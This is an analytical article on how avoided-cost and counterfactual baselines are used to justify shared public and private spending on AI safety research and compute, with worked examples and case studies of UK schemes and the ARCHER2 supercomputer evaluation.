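# Counterfactual cost justifications for shared AI safety and compute spending

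## What it means to justify spending by the costs it avoids

A counterfactual cost justification is an argument that spending is worthwhile because of the costs it avoids. A town might justify a flood wall, for example, by comparing its price with the flood damage expected without it. Governments and AI companies reason in the same way when they jointly fund AI safety research, tests of new AI models, and the computing power for both. They argue that sharing the spending avoids duplicated work or more expensive private supply, or that it makes a disaster less likely. Every such argument compares what happened with what would have happened without the spending, which nobody can observe.

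Compute, or computing power, means the specialised chips, and the time on them, that developers use to train, run and test AI models. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also includes software and data centres, so the "compute costs" that two schemes report may not cover the same things. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a leading AI company, divides the company's compute among serving customers, capability research (which makes models more powerful) and safety research. All three use the same chips, so a company that gives chip time to safety research bears an opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use it gives up, even if no money changes hands.

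AI safety research is technical work on making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts it (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). That research agenda has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. AI safety research covers testing models for dangerous abilities, building them to behave as their developers intend, monitoring them in use, and preparing society for failures that these measures don't prevent.

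Spending is joint when two or more parties fund one piece of work and share the results. They may contribute money or other resources, such as staff or computing credits. Joint schemes can be small. *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, November 2024) reported that the American and British government institutes for AI safety had together tested a model from the AI company Anthropic. A much larger scheme is the proposed "CERN for AI", which Chatham House has examined. CERN is the European physics laboratory funded by 23 member states, and an AI version would need its own data centres.

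### The parts of a claim

The baseline, or counterfactual, is what would have happened without the spending under review. An avoided cost is a cost in the baseline that the spending makes unnecessary or less likely. *18 CFR Part 292*, a US electricity regulation, includes a baseline in its definition of a utility's "avoided costs", which are the extra costs of the power the utility would have had to generate or buy "but for" its purchase from a qualifying small producer.

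The electricity rule also shows the four parts that any avoided-cost claim needs. The first is a baseline, in which the utility obtains the power some other way. The second is the purchase's effect on that baseline, which is the amount of power the utility no longer has to find. The third is the money value of that effect, which is the cost of finding that power. The fourth is a division of the gain between the parties, which the law limits. Under *§ 292.304 Rates for purchases*, no utility has to pay more than its avoided cost. If the power would have cost the utility $60 and the small producer charges $50, the utility keeps $10. If the producer charges the full $60, the utility has avoided a cost of $60 but is no better off.

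A claim about AI safety spending needs the same four parts: a baseline, an effect on it, a money value for the effect, and a share of the result credited to each payer. These are much harder to supply for AI safety than for a utility, which can work out what it would have paid from fuel bills and market prices. A government that funds safety research has to say what companies and other governments would have studied without that funding, how much the extra research changed, and what the change was worth. Careful work often stops before the last steps. For example, Gan estimates the services an AI company's customers would lose under certain safety guarantees and the risk that would remain, but reports the two separately, without converting one into the other. Stopping there is reasonable, but anyone who wants a single figure for costs avoided has to supply the money value and defend it.

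Official appraisal rules prescribe how a government department should choose its baseline, but the logic of the claim is the same whoever is paying.

### Three kinds of avoided cost

The most tangible kind of avoided cost is that of doing the same work twice, or of paying more to do it separately than together. Budgets can show this cost, because payers can often say what they had planned to spend. Even so, the figures are less certain than they look. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, publishes a yearly tally of gains from its recommendations on duplicated programmes, other savings and extra revenue. GAO's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) puts the total since 2011 at about $774.3 billion. GAO calls the underlying figures "rough estimates", drawn from sources with different periods, data and assumptions. It also found that the bodies coordinating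 shared services across the US government, such as payroll and travel, lack comprehensive data on whether those services avoid costs as intended.

GAO also says it can be appropriate for several agencies to work in the same area. A second team that tests the same AI model independently may catch what the first team missed. If a joint test removes that check, part of the apparent saving is a reduction in quality, and whoever claims the saving should count that reduction as a cost.

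Spending can also avoid costs by making harm less likely, but then there is no cancelled invoice to show what was saved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, and a scheme can act on either. Most arguments for safety research concern the probability, so they need estimates of how likely the harm was in the baseline and how much less likely it became. There is very little evidence for the second estimate. Gan calls this missing quantity the productivity of safety research, meaning how much protection a given amount of research provides, and states that nobody has measured it in units of hazard.

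The remaining kind of avoided cost comes from delay or rivalry. Safety work takes time, and a company or country that slows down to do it may lose customers or its lead over a competitor. A joint scheme that produces the same protection sooner avoids some of that cost. In Gan's numerical scenario, which rests on the judgments of a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, a company must halve the danger from the most advanced model about 5.8 times to bring it under a set monthly limit. With all of the company's compute on safety research, that takes at least 17.2 months. If a joint programme made the research 10% more productive, the minimum would fall to about 15.6 months. The value of saving a month and a half depends on how far behind the rival is. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader's progress halted.

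Appraisers can count the cost of rivalry twice. Competition may push developers to cut back on precautions, which is often called a "race to the bottom". If a joint scheme eases that pressure and developers test their models more thoroughly as a result, the benefit is a lower probability of harm. Listing "less racing" and "less risk" as separate benefits counts that benefit twice, unless "less racing" covers something else, such as months of delay that developers avoid.

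### The general sum

With all effects measured against the same baseline, the calculation is short:

Net benefit = S + (p₀ − p₁) × L − C

S is the resource cost saved, meaning the money, staff time and compute that the payers would have spent in the baseline but no longer need to. The probability of the harm is p₀ in the baseline and p₁ with the scheme, and L is the money value of the loss if the harm occurs. C is the full cost of the scheme, including contributions in kind. An avoided delay counts towards S once someone has put a money value on the time saved. Any effect of rivalry on safety is included in p₁.

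A scheme that costs £10 million and replaces £4 million of separate work loses £6 million on those figures alone. If it also lowers the chance of a £20 billion loss from 1 per cent to 0.95 per cent, it avoids an expected loss of £10 million (0.0005 × £20 billion) and comes out £4 million ahead. If the chance falls only to 0.99 per cent, the avoided expected loss is £2 million and the scheme is £4 million behind. Nobody could tell the two cases apart from what happens afterwards, because the loss will almost certainly not occur in either.

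### Two agencies and one test

The savings from avoiding duplicated work also depend on the baseline, though they look much safer than the rest of the sum. For example, two government agencies are each prepared to spend £2 million testing the same AI model. A joint test would cost £2.5 million, more than either agency's own test because it must answer both sets of questions. Compared with separate tests, which would have cost £4 million in total, the joint test saves £1.5 million.

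If instead only one of the agencies would have gone ahead, the baseline cost is £2 million and the joint test costs £0.5 million more. The joint test is still a good purchase if the information it gives the second agency, which would otherwise have had none, is worth the extra money.

| What would have happened without the joint test | Baseline spending | Cost of joint test | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
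| Both agencies test | £4 million | £2.5 million | £1.5 million |
| One agency tests | £2 million | £2.5 million | −£0.5 million |
| Neither agency tests | £0 | £2.5 million | −£2.5 million |

The test, the model and the invoice are the same in every row. If the first agency was certain to test and the second would have tested with probability q, the expected saving in millions of pounds is 2 + 2q − 2.5, or 2q − 0.5. The joint test therefore saves money on average only if q is above one quarter. An agency's announcement that it intends to test is some evidence about q, but weaker evidence than a signed contract or a line in its budget.

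The way the agencies split the bill can hide this. Suppose each pays £1.25 million, and only the first would have tested alone. The first agency has cut its own spending by £0.75 million and can truthfully report a saving. The second is spending £1.25 million it would not otherwise have spent, so total public spending has risen by £0.5 million.

The table leaves out another realistic baseline, in which one agency runs its test and passes the results to the other. The *Mission Statement* of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies, lists both joint exercises and sharing results from domestic tests as work its members may do. The joint test again costs £0.5 million more than this baseline, but here the second agency would have had the information anyway. The extra money gives the second agency a say in what the test measures and first-hand knowledge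 of how it went. That could be worth paying for if the agencies do not fully trust each other's methods, but the spending should then be justified on grounds of trust, not savings.

The network's own exercises seem to fit this reading better than the cost-saving one. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise in 2024, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes it as a proof of concept, meant to begin clarifying how to carry out international testing. A later exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages had the similar purpose of building a shared and better way of testing, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Anyone counting the cost of several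 national tests as a saving from such work would first have to show that those tests would otherwise have happened.

### Safety knowledge as a public good

Economists have a more general reason to expect joint payment to make sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the standard definition of a public good as one where one person's use does not reduce anyone else's, and nobody can stop people who have not paid from using it. National defence is the usual example, while a grain of rice has neither property.

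Knowledge about AI safety is fairly close to a public good. If one laboratory discovers how to detect that a model is concealing an ability, a hundred others can use the method without depleting it. It is also hard to keep the method from them for long, because researchers in the field tend to publish openly. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, accept this for the knowledge but not for the compute, research funding and specialised talent that produce it, which are scarce and which their owners can withhold. While one team is using a chip, for example, no other team can. So the public-good argument supports paying jointly for research results that everyone can use, but it does not by itself support buying a shared computer. That requires showing either that shared provision is cheaper or that the machine will produce public knowledge that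 would not otherwise exist.

The fit is imperfect even for knowledge, because some safety methods also make models more capable, and governments may prefer to keep those to themselves. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Singer, 2025) concludes that the risks and benefits of sharing depend on the area of research, and lists methods for verifying what AI developers are doing as one of the more suitable areas.

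Where the definition does fit, joint payment is worthwhile if the payers' valuations add up to more than the cost. If each of the two agencies values the test results at £1.5 million, neither will pay £2 million for a test of its own. Together they value the results at £3 million, so they gain £0.5 million by running a joint test that costs £2.5 million.

The public-good argument predicts that payers acting alone will do too little, whereas the duplication argument assumes that each of them would have done the whole job. In the public-good case, the joint test is worth running even though it saves nothing, because otherwise nobody would test. Both arguments can hold in one programme for different pieces of work, but applying both to the same piece requires two incompatible baselines.

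The argument also does not fix an amount. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives good grounds to suspect an undersupply of exploratory safety research, since its benefits spill over to others while its costs are fixed and fall at the start. But a finance ministry cannot tell from a suspected shortage whether to spend £10 million or £10 billion. It would need to know how much the results are worth to each beneficiary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody can observe these valuations, and that people who expect a bill in proportion to their answer have a reason to understate them. Suppose two agencies each value a test at £1.5 million but report £1 million. The reported total is £2 million, so a test that costs more than that does not go ahead, even though it is worth £3 million to them.

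## The reasons governments and AI companies give for paying jointly

Governments and AI companies often argue that joint spending on AI safety will build public trust in AI, make disasters less likely or strengthen a country's position. They rarely defend it by adding up the costs it avoids. For example, the official announcements of three recent British schemes explain at length why the money matters, but none states a baseline or estimates an avoided cost.

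The Alignment Project is a research fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. Alignment means getting AI systems to act as people intend. The US chipmaker Nvidia has separately pledged computing time to British safety researchers. The AI Biosecurity Lab will use AI against biological threats, supported by public money and by credits from AI companies that let it use their models for free. A proposed European "CERN for AI" would be far larger than all three.

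| Scheme | Size | Main reasons given | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million | Public trust, control of AI, a wider range of research | Adoption, less harm, better research |
| Nvidia's pledge | $50 million a year in compute for five years | Stronger safeguards, British research leadership | Less harm, affordability, prestige |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million of public money, up to £200 million from companies | Earlier detection of outbreaks, faster vaccines, national resilience | Less harm, sovereignty, prestige |
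| European CERN for AI (proposed) | €30 to 35 billion over three years | Fragmented research, too little scale | Less duplication, affordability |

### Public trust

The British government launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had passed £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had awarded grants to 60 projects in eight countries. The UK government's launch announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, describes trust as one of the largest barriers to AI adoption. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, repeated the point in the government's February announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Canada contributed C$1 million, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Government of Canada partners with United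 Kingdom* (2025) linked the contribution to prosperity and economic growth as well as security.

Wider use of AI would be a gain that a government could count alongside any avoided costs. To do so, it would have to show that the research makes AI safer, that people trust AI more as a result, and that they then use it in valuable ways. Neither British announcement quantifies any of these steps.

Trust can also grow without an improvement in safety. Suppose 1,000 organisations use an AI system, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a failure that costs £1 million. The expected loss is £10 million. If another 200 organisations adopt the system because they hear about a large safety fund, before its research has found anything, the expected loss rises to £12 million. The research would have to cut the failure rate to about 0.83 per cent to bring the loss back to £10 million. The new users may still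 gain more than they lose, but an appraisal that counts their gains should also count their expected losses.

The fund's backers give reasons that fit the avoided-cost framework. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, said at the launch that he hoped the project would make advanced AI more likely to serve people safely. This is an argument about the probability of harm, though he did not say how much the project might change it. Charlotte Deane, head of the research council EPSRC, came closest to the duplication argument when she said that coordination with AISI would make British AI research more coherent. She did not identify any overlapping work that it would replace.

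In its research spending plans, DSIT (2025), the British science and technology department that runs AISI, estimates that public research has an average long-run net benefit of £8 for each pound spent. Applying that average to the whole £27 million Alignment Project would give £216 million. But nobody has shown that alignment research performs like the average for public research, and part of the £27 million is not public money.

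DSIT also estimates that each public pound draws in £2 of private research spending on average. The British government can be credited with attracting OpenAI's £5.6 million only if OpenAI would not otherwise have paid for similar research outside the company.

### Why OpenAI pays for research it does not control

In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, published when it joined the fund, OpenAI argues that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe. It says companies like itself are well placed to do research that needs their most advanced models and a lot of compute. They have no such advantage in many kinds of theoretical work, and nobody yet knows which approaches will still work as AI becomes more capable. OpenAI therefore wants outside teams to test assumptions different from its own.

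Funding a second research approach to raise the chance of success is reasonable, but it is an argument for spending more. Suppose two approaches each have a 20 per cent chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 36 per cent (1 − 0.8 × 0.8), so the second team adds 16 percentage points. If both depend on the same assumption and so succeed or fail together, the chance remains 20 per cent and the second team adds nothing. The second team does not save the cost of the first in either case.

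Ministers make a similar claim about countries. In DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, Narayan says of the risks that "No country can tackle that alone." This could mean that one country cannot afford the work, in which case cooperation would not remove any duplication. Or it could mean that each country would do part of the work and miss the rest. Cooperation might then save some money, but most of its value would come from filling the gaps. Cost was probably not what kept OpenAI from working alone, since it later committed £100 million in credits and model access to the AI Biosecurity Lab, several times the size of the whole Alignment Project.

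OpenAI also comes closer than the other funders to claiming additionality, meaning that its money produced something that would not otherwise have happened. It says its grant increased the number of expert-vetted projects the fund could support in that round. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives figures that allow a rough check. More than 800 teams applied, AISI shortlisted 101 proposals, and 60 received funding. If the whole £27 million went to those projects, the average was £450,000, and OpenAI's contribution paid for about 12 of them. The shortlist included 41 other proposals, so the fund did not lack candidates.

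Based on these averages, OpenAI's money added at most 12 projects. It added fewer if another funder would have replaced OpenAI, or if some of the teams would have found grants elsewhere. For example, if a third of the 12 would have gone ahead anyway, it added eight.

In February, AISI expected to open a second round in the summer. If that round had been certain to fund the same teams, OpenAI's money would only have let them start earlier. But AISI's website for the fund, *The Alignment Project*, now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants. This makes it more likely that the extra projects would have gone unfunded without OpenAI's money, at least for a while.

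CIFAR, the research organisation that handled Canada's contribution to the Alignment Project, has announced four projects under the joint fund, at C$165,000 each for the first year. They belong to CIFAR's own AI safety programme, which already had 12 other projects. If Canada would have funded the four through that programme anyway, the joint fund's total includes money that would have been spent without it.

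Other critics doubt that a voluntary fund can do enough. City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reported that some researchers were sceptical because private companies control most access to the most powerful systems. OpenAI partly concedes this, since its division of labour has the companies do much of the research that needs such access. But it argues that theoretical work can matter without that access, and could matter most if today's methods stop working.

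### Computing as a gift

Much of the private contribution to these schemes is in kind. Amazon's cloud business offered the Alignment Project up to £5 million in computing credits for experiments that the government described as beyond typical academic reach. If that is accurate, the credits pay for experiments that researchers would not otherwise have run, so their value depends on what those experiments find rather than on any money saved.

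Nvidia's pledge of October 2026 is much larger. The company values it at $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year, which is more than half of AISI's planned annual budget. The compute will come from Nvidia's British cloud partners and will support research on the safety and security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* discusses the gift in the context of Britain's ambition to become a global centre for AI governance and security. In its announcement, Nvidia also mentions support for the British computing industry. When it made the pledge, Nvidia had not yet agreed on suppliers or commercial terms, so the gift's cost to Nvidia may differ from $250 million.

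The $50 million-a-year gift of compute saves British researchers only what they would otherwise have spent on it. If they would have rented $10 million of the same compute each year, the gift saves them $10 million a year, and the other $40 million supports research that would not otherwise have happened. That research could be worth much more or much less than $40 million. Nvidia's announcement does not include an estimate of how much compute the researchers would have bought without the gift.

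The headline figure for the AI Biosecurity Lab combines cash and in-kind contributions. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* describes backing of up to £300 million, of which £100 million is government funding. OpenAI is to provide £100 million in compute and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic is to provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. If serving £200 million of credits costs the companies £80 million in chips, electricity and staff, the scheme uses £180 million of resources, not £300 million. The cost is higher if the companies are short of chips and have to turn away paying customers, so a fair appraisal has to establish whether they are.

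The lab's purpose fits the avoided-cost framework well. The Cabinet Office expects it to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up vaccine and treatment development. Earlier detection mostly reduces the severity of an outbreak, while other work might make a deliberate attack less likely to succeed. Economists have ways to value both, but the announcement estimates neither. The announcement also says that increasingly capable AI creates new biological risks. Some of the harm expected without the lab could therefore come from the kind of product its corporate funders sell.

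Agencies such as the UK Health Security Agency and the government's defence laboratory already work on biological threats. The Cabinet Office describes them as partners that the new lab will support. This is a plausible answer to the worry that the lab will duplicate their work, but a list of the work the agencies plan to stop, share or hand over would make it more convincing.

### National independence and prestige

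HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes the lab as part of a larger package that includes an extra £120 million for AISI. The Treasury argues that its recent AI investments will reduce British dependence on other countries and give investors the confidence to build in Britain.

Independence can count as an avoided cost, because a domestic alternative reduces the expected loss if a foreign supplier might cut off a service that the country relies on. The lab fits this argument poorly, though, because it will rely on credits from two American companies. When the credits run out, it will have to pay for the models, find another supplier or do without them. The lab may still build British expertise that would remain after a change of supplier, and the Treasury's case is stronger for that expertise than for the credits.

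Prestige is harder to count. The Cabinet Office calls the lab the world's first dedicated AI biosecurity organisation, and ministers described both Nvidia's gift and the companies' credits as a vote of confidence in Britain. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, interprets the wider strategy as an attempt to stay relevant as an "honest broker" while the United States and China lead in building AI models. Such a reputation may attract researchers and give Britain more say over international rules. But if a researcher moves from Toronto to London, part of Britain's gain is Canada's loss. A purely British appraisal might include the whole gain, but an appraisal for all the countries sharing the cost should subtract the losses.

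### A shared European laboratory

The largest proposal relies more directly on the savings from pooling. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has proposed a European "CERN for AI" that would cost €30 to 35 billion over three years, about a thousand times the size of the Alignment Project. Its supporters argue that European AI research is split between countries and that no single European effort is large enough to compete with the leading companies.

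The arguments from fragmentation and scale justify different parts of the laboratory's cost. Fragmentation is an argument about duplicated work, so it justifies only the spending that the laboratory would replace. If the laboratory costs €30 billion and replaces €5 billion of separate national spending, fragmentation justifies €5 billion of the cost. The other €25 billion has to be justified by what a large laboratory could achieve and smaller ones could not.

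Critics object that the laboratory might repeat work that companies, universities and the EU's planned AI "gigafactories" would do anyway. Supporters can reply that independent repetition is valuable when the original work comes from a company with a product to sell, and that a public laboratory could study questions with no commercial return. Both are good answers for particular projects, such as checking a company's safety claims. They are weaker for training a large general-purpose model, which is very expensive and which several companies already do.

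A more serious objection is that a laboratory founded for safety could end up making AI more powerful. Nvidia's pledge already raises a small version of this problem, because one named recipient of its compute is BOLD, a laboratory led by the University of Oxford. According to the UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*, BOLD will develop AI systems that learn more efficiently and adapt to new situations. UKRI, the public agency that funds BOLD, lists helping to secure Britain's "sovereign capability in AI" among the laboratory's aims. These are capability research aims, though BOLD also wants AI to be more open and better aligned with human needs.

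Nvidia says its compute will be dedicated to safety and security research, and that most of it will go to the wider research community. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also argues that capability and safety "must advance together". The restriction helps, but it may not ensure that the gift adds to safety research, because BOLD and a second new laboratory already have access to public computing power worth tens of millions of pounds. If BOLD would otherwise have used some of its public compute for safety work, Nvidia's gift frees that compute for something else, and the net effect may be more capability research. Checking this would require BOLD's computing plans from before the gift. The same check would be much more important for a laboratory that spends €10 billion a year.

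### Slower progress as a way of paying

Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, argues for a different kind of contribution in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He values slower AI progress because it allows safety work. A company that slows down loses time, and everyone benefits if the risk falls.

The benefit of a slowdown depends on what developers do with the time. In Gan's scenario, each halving of the danger takes about three months even if the company puts all its compute into safety research. A three-month slowdown would therefore halve the danger at best. It would reduce the danger less if the company kept using most of its chips to serve customers, and it would add no benefit if the company would have done the same safety work without slowing down.

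OpenAI says it favours releasing models gradually while strengthening safeguards, because real-world use reveals problems early and provides evidence about what works. If that is right, a long delay could postpone some of the evidence that safety researchers need. It could also postpone benefits such as the faster vaccine development that the AI Biosecurity Lab hopes to get from advanced models. Amodei's argument is strongest where researchers already know which problems they need to solve and mainly lack time, while OpenAI's is stronger where problems appear only in use and early failures are small enough to recover from.

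A company that slows down alone risks losing customers to a faster rival, so companies have a reason to slow down together, although antitrust law limits what competitors can agree to.

### What national institutes spend

A government AI safety institute can save no more than its budget by avoiding duplicated work. DSIT plans to give AISI £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the following four years, enough to maintain its existing operations. The Treasury's £120 million is on top of that. Spread evenly over those four years, it would raise the annual budget to £90 million, but the Treasury's announcement does not specify a period.

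The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American equivalent of Britain's AISI, will receive about $10 million this year. This is a press figure, not one from a federal budget document. AISI has about $80 million a year, eight times as much. The newspaper puts the American figure next to £360 million (about $480 million) of government money for AISI, but that sum equals six years of AISI's planned budget.

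Even if everything the American institute did repeated British work, removing the overlap would save only about $10 million a year, one fifth of the annual value of Nvidia's pledge. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have similar institutes, so the total overlap could be larger, and AI companies may duplicate much more work among themselves. But the savings from removing overlap between the British and American institutes could justify only a small joint scheme. Supporters of a larger one would need to show that it produces research nobody would otherwise have done, or that it makes serious harm less likely.

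## The baseline, tested on a shared supercomputer

The British government has rules for choosing a baseline, and consultants have used similar methods to evaluate ARCHER2, a supercomputer that researchers across the UK share. ARCHER2 mainly runs scientific simulations, such as models of the climate or new materials, but its evaluation is useful for AI spending because the consultants set out their assumptions in unusual detail and a government that buys compute for AI researchers has to choose a baseline in the same way.

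### Doing nothing and business as usual

The UK government's *Green Book (2026)* sets rules that departments must follow when they propose significant spending. Every shortlist of options must include business as usual, the outcome officials expect if current arrangements continue and the proposal does not go ahead. Business as usual differs from doing nothing because people keep pursuing their aims and public bodies keep spending their existing budgets. For a new supercomputer, a do-nothing baseline leaves the country without one, whereas under business as usual researchers might carry on with an old machine, queue for a university's computer, or rent computers over the internet from a cloud provider.

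The UK government warns that if officials exaggerate the costs and risks of business as usual, the proposal will look better than it is, and if they understate them, it will look worse.

A fair baseline separates additionality from deadweight, the Green Book's word for outcomes that would have happened anyway. In computing, deadweight often comes from substitution or displacement. *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2* (Herr, 2025), an evaluation by the consultancy London Economics for the research council EPSRC, defines both terms. Substitution happens when researchers use the new machine because it is more convenient, more powerful or cheaper, although another machine would have been adequate. Displacement happens when the new machine leads others to invest less in computers, as when a university cancels its own purchase.

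Suppose a government spends £10 million on a shared computer that runs 100 research projects, each worth £0.3 million.

| What would have happened without the shared computer | Value of extra research | Other spending saved | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the projects | £30 million | £0 | £20 million |
| 40 projects run on existing machines | £18 million | £0 | £8 million |
| 40 run on existing machines, and a university buys a £4 million computer for another 20 | £12 million | £4 million | £6 million |

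Substitution lowers the figure from £20 million to £8 million, and displacement lowers it further to £6 million. The table assumes that the existing machines stand idle once the 40 projects leave. If those machines run 20 other projects of the same value, the country gains another £6 million.

The benefit-cost ratio in the last row depends on how the appraiser counts the university's £4 million. The ratio is 1.6 (£16 million divided by £10 million) if the money counts as a benefit and 2 (£12 million divided by £6 million) if it counts as a reduction in cost, but the net benefit is £6 million either way.

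This is one reason to be wary of ranking schemes by their ratios. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) rejects arbitrary thresholds and says that a ratio below one does not automatically mean poor value. In practice, the people who choose research facilities seem to give ratios little weight. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, found in *DSIT's investment in research infrastructure* (2026) that decision-makers at the funding agency UKRI relied mainly on qualitative judgements of scientific merit. The economic cases took considerable time to produce but did not make clear how uncertain the benefits were.

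### ARCHER2 against two baselines

ARCHER2, at the University of Edinburgh, replaced an older machine, ARCHER, and opened fully in November 2021. Herr puts the cost at £99.6 million for buying the machine and running it until its planned closure in November 2026. The evaluation also counts £411.9 million of public research grants as a cost, because the benefits include the results of the research those grants funded.

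Herr compares ARCHER2 with having no national machine of its kind, and then with keeping the old one. The net benefits below follow from Herr's figures.

| | ARCHER2 instead of nothing | Old machine instead of nothing | ARCHER2 instead of old machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | £4,266 million | £1,464 million | £2,802 million |
| Public cost, including grants | £512 million | £217 million | £294 million |
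| Return per £1 | £8.3 | £6.7 | £9.5 |
| Net benefit | £3,754 million | £1,247 million | £2,508 million |

The return is higher against the old machine, even though it is the more demanding baseline. On these estimates, the old machine returns £6.7 per pound on the first £217 million, and moving up to ARCHER2 returns £9.5 per pound on the next £294 million. The £8.3 figure is the average across both amounts. But the net benefit is about £1.2 billion smaller against the old machine, because that machine would have produced some of the benefits anyway. An advocate could therefore pick the baseline that contributes the larger ratio or the one that gives the larger total.

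Four fifths of the cost in the first column is grants, so £8.3 is the return per £1 spent on a supercomputer and a large research programme together. That cost includes only public money. The research on ARCHER2 also had about £51 million of charitable and private funding between 2021 and 2025, and Herr counts the benefits of the research it funded but not the funding itself. Adding it on the same basis would lower the return to roughly £7.7.

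### Pricing the work that could have moved to the cloud

One part of the evaluation is an avoided-cost calculation in the strict sense. It values researchers' access to ARCHER2 by what they would have paid a cloud provider:

Avoided cost = core-hours × (cloud price − ARCHER2 access charge)

A core-hour is one hour on one processor core, and each ARCHER2 unit has 128 cores. In May 2025, Herr took list prices from six commercial providers, which ranged from £0.028 to £0.094 per core-hour and averaged £0.065. ARCHER2's notional access charge is far lower, at £0.0016 per core-hour for research that its own funding councils support and £0.003 for other research.

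Most of the academic work on ARCHER2 would never have gone to the cloud. Multiplying this difference by all of that work would therefore overstate the saving, putting it at almost £2 billion, or about £19 for each £1 spent on the machine. Herr instead uses a survey of ARCHER2's users to divide the research into three parts.

| Share of research | What would have happened without ARCHER2 | What the evaluation counts |
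|---|---|---|
| 65% | Researchers could not have done it | Publications and wider economic benefits |
| 10% | Researchers would have rented cloud computing | The avoided cost |
| 25% | Researchers would have used other public machines | Nothing |

The 10 per cent comes from multiplying the 35 per cent of work that could have gone elsewhere by the 28 per cent of users for whom the cloud was a plausible alternative. Pricing only that 10 per cent gives an avoided cost of £188.9 million.

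This figure is net of ARCHER2's access charge, but not of the machine's full cost. The charge is so small next to the cloud price that it reduces the saving by only about £5 million. Subtracting the full cost of £99.6 million from the £188.9 million saving would therefore count that £5 million twice. The same overlap affects any ratio that divides the saving by the machine's cost, though correcting it would barely change the result.

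Under Herr's central assumptions, the avoided cloud bill for a tenth of the research is 1.9 times the cost of the whole machine. This is the evaluation's best evidence that sharing a computer saved money, but the result depends heavily on the cloud price and on who would have paid it. At the lowest of the six prices, the saving falls to about £79 million, which is less than the machine cost.

The 28 per cent is also generous, because it includes users who said they were neither likely nor unlikely to turn to the cloud. Only 14 per cent said they were likely to, and counting them alone would halve the saving to about £94 million. Users would also probably have bought less computing than they used on ARCHER2, because access is free to researchers and people generally use more of something when it is free. As with Nvidia's gift of compute to British researchers, the saving should include only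 what users would otherwise have spent.

Other assumptions work in the opposite direction. The list prices leave out data storage, data transfer and technical support, which would have added to the cloud bill. Counting nothing for the 25 per cent of research that could have used other public machines may also be too strict. It is correct if those machines had spare time, but a government review in 2023 found that British researchers were already short of compute. If ARCHER2's users had moved to full machines, they would have displaced other projects, and the country would have lost that research instead.

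### Grants that would have been spent anyway

Herr attributes £3.7 billion of the £4.3 billion in benefits, or 87 per cent, to spillovers. These are the gains that research brings to the wider economy when, for example, a company builds on published findings.

The estimate uses earlier Frontier Economics research on the average return to public research spending. Herr assumes that each £1 of public research raises output by 40p a year, starting after six years and lasting for twenty. That adds up to £8, or £4.6 after discounting, which gives less weight to later benefits, at the Green Book's standard rate of 3.5 per cent a year.

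Multiplying £4.6 by the £411.9 million of public grants gives £1.9 billion, about half of the reported £3.7 billion. The privately funded research adds little, so the rest must come from some other input or adjustment. If spillovers were £1.9 billion, the overall return would be about £4.8 per £1 instead of £8.3. Anyone relying on the higher figure should ask London Economics for the full calculation.

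Even if the total were correct, the baseline would still be a problem. Herr acknowledges that without ARCHER2, the research councils would likely have spent the grant money on other research, which would also have led to publications. That research would presumably have had spillovers too.

Herr's alternative ratio fits this baseline better. It leaves out the spillovers, the grants and most of the value of the publications, and divides the remaining £517 million of benefits by the machine's £99.6 million cost, giving a return of £5.2 per £1. This figure is often more useful for deciding whether to buy a computer, because it does not credit the computer with the whole return on a grant budget that would have existed anyway. If the council that funds the computer and the council that funds the research both claim that whole return, they count it twice.

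Leaving out the spillovers means assuming that the other research would have been exactly as valuable. If the other research would have produced spillovers 10 per cent smaller, another £372 million of benefit is due to ARCHER2, and the return on the machine rises from £5.2 to £8.9. If they would have been 10 per cent larger, the return falls to £1.5, and at about 11 per cent larger, the machine only breaks even. The evaluation does not measure this difference, which would be very hard to measure.

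Herr also ran 10,000 simulations with varying assumptions. 90% of the results fell between £4.6 and £24.1 per £1, and the average was £13.4. Herr takes this as a sign that the central estimate of £8.3 is conservative.

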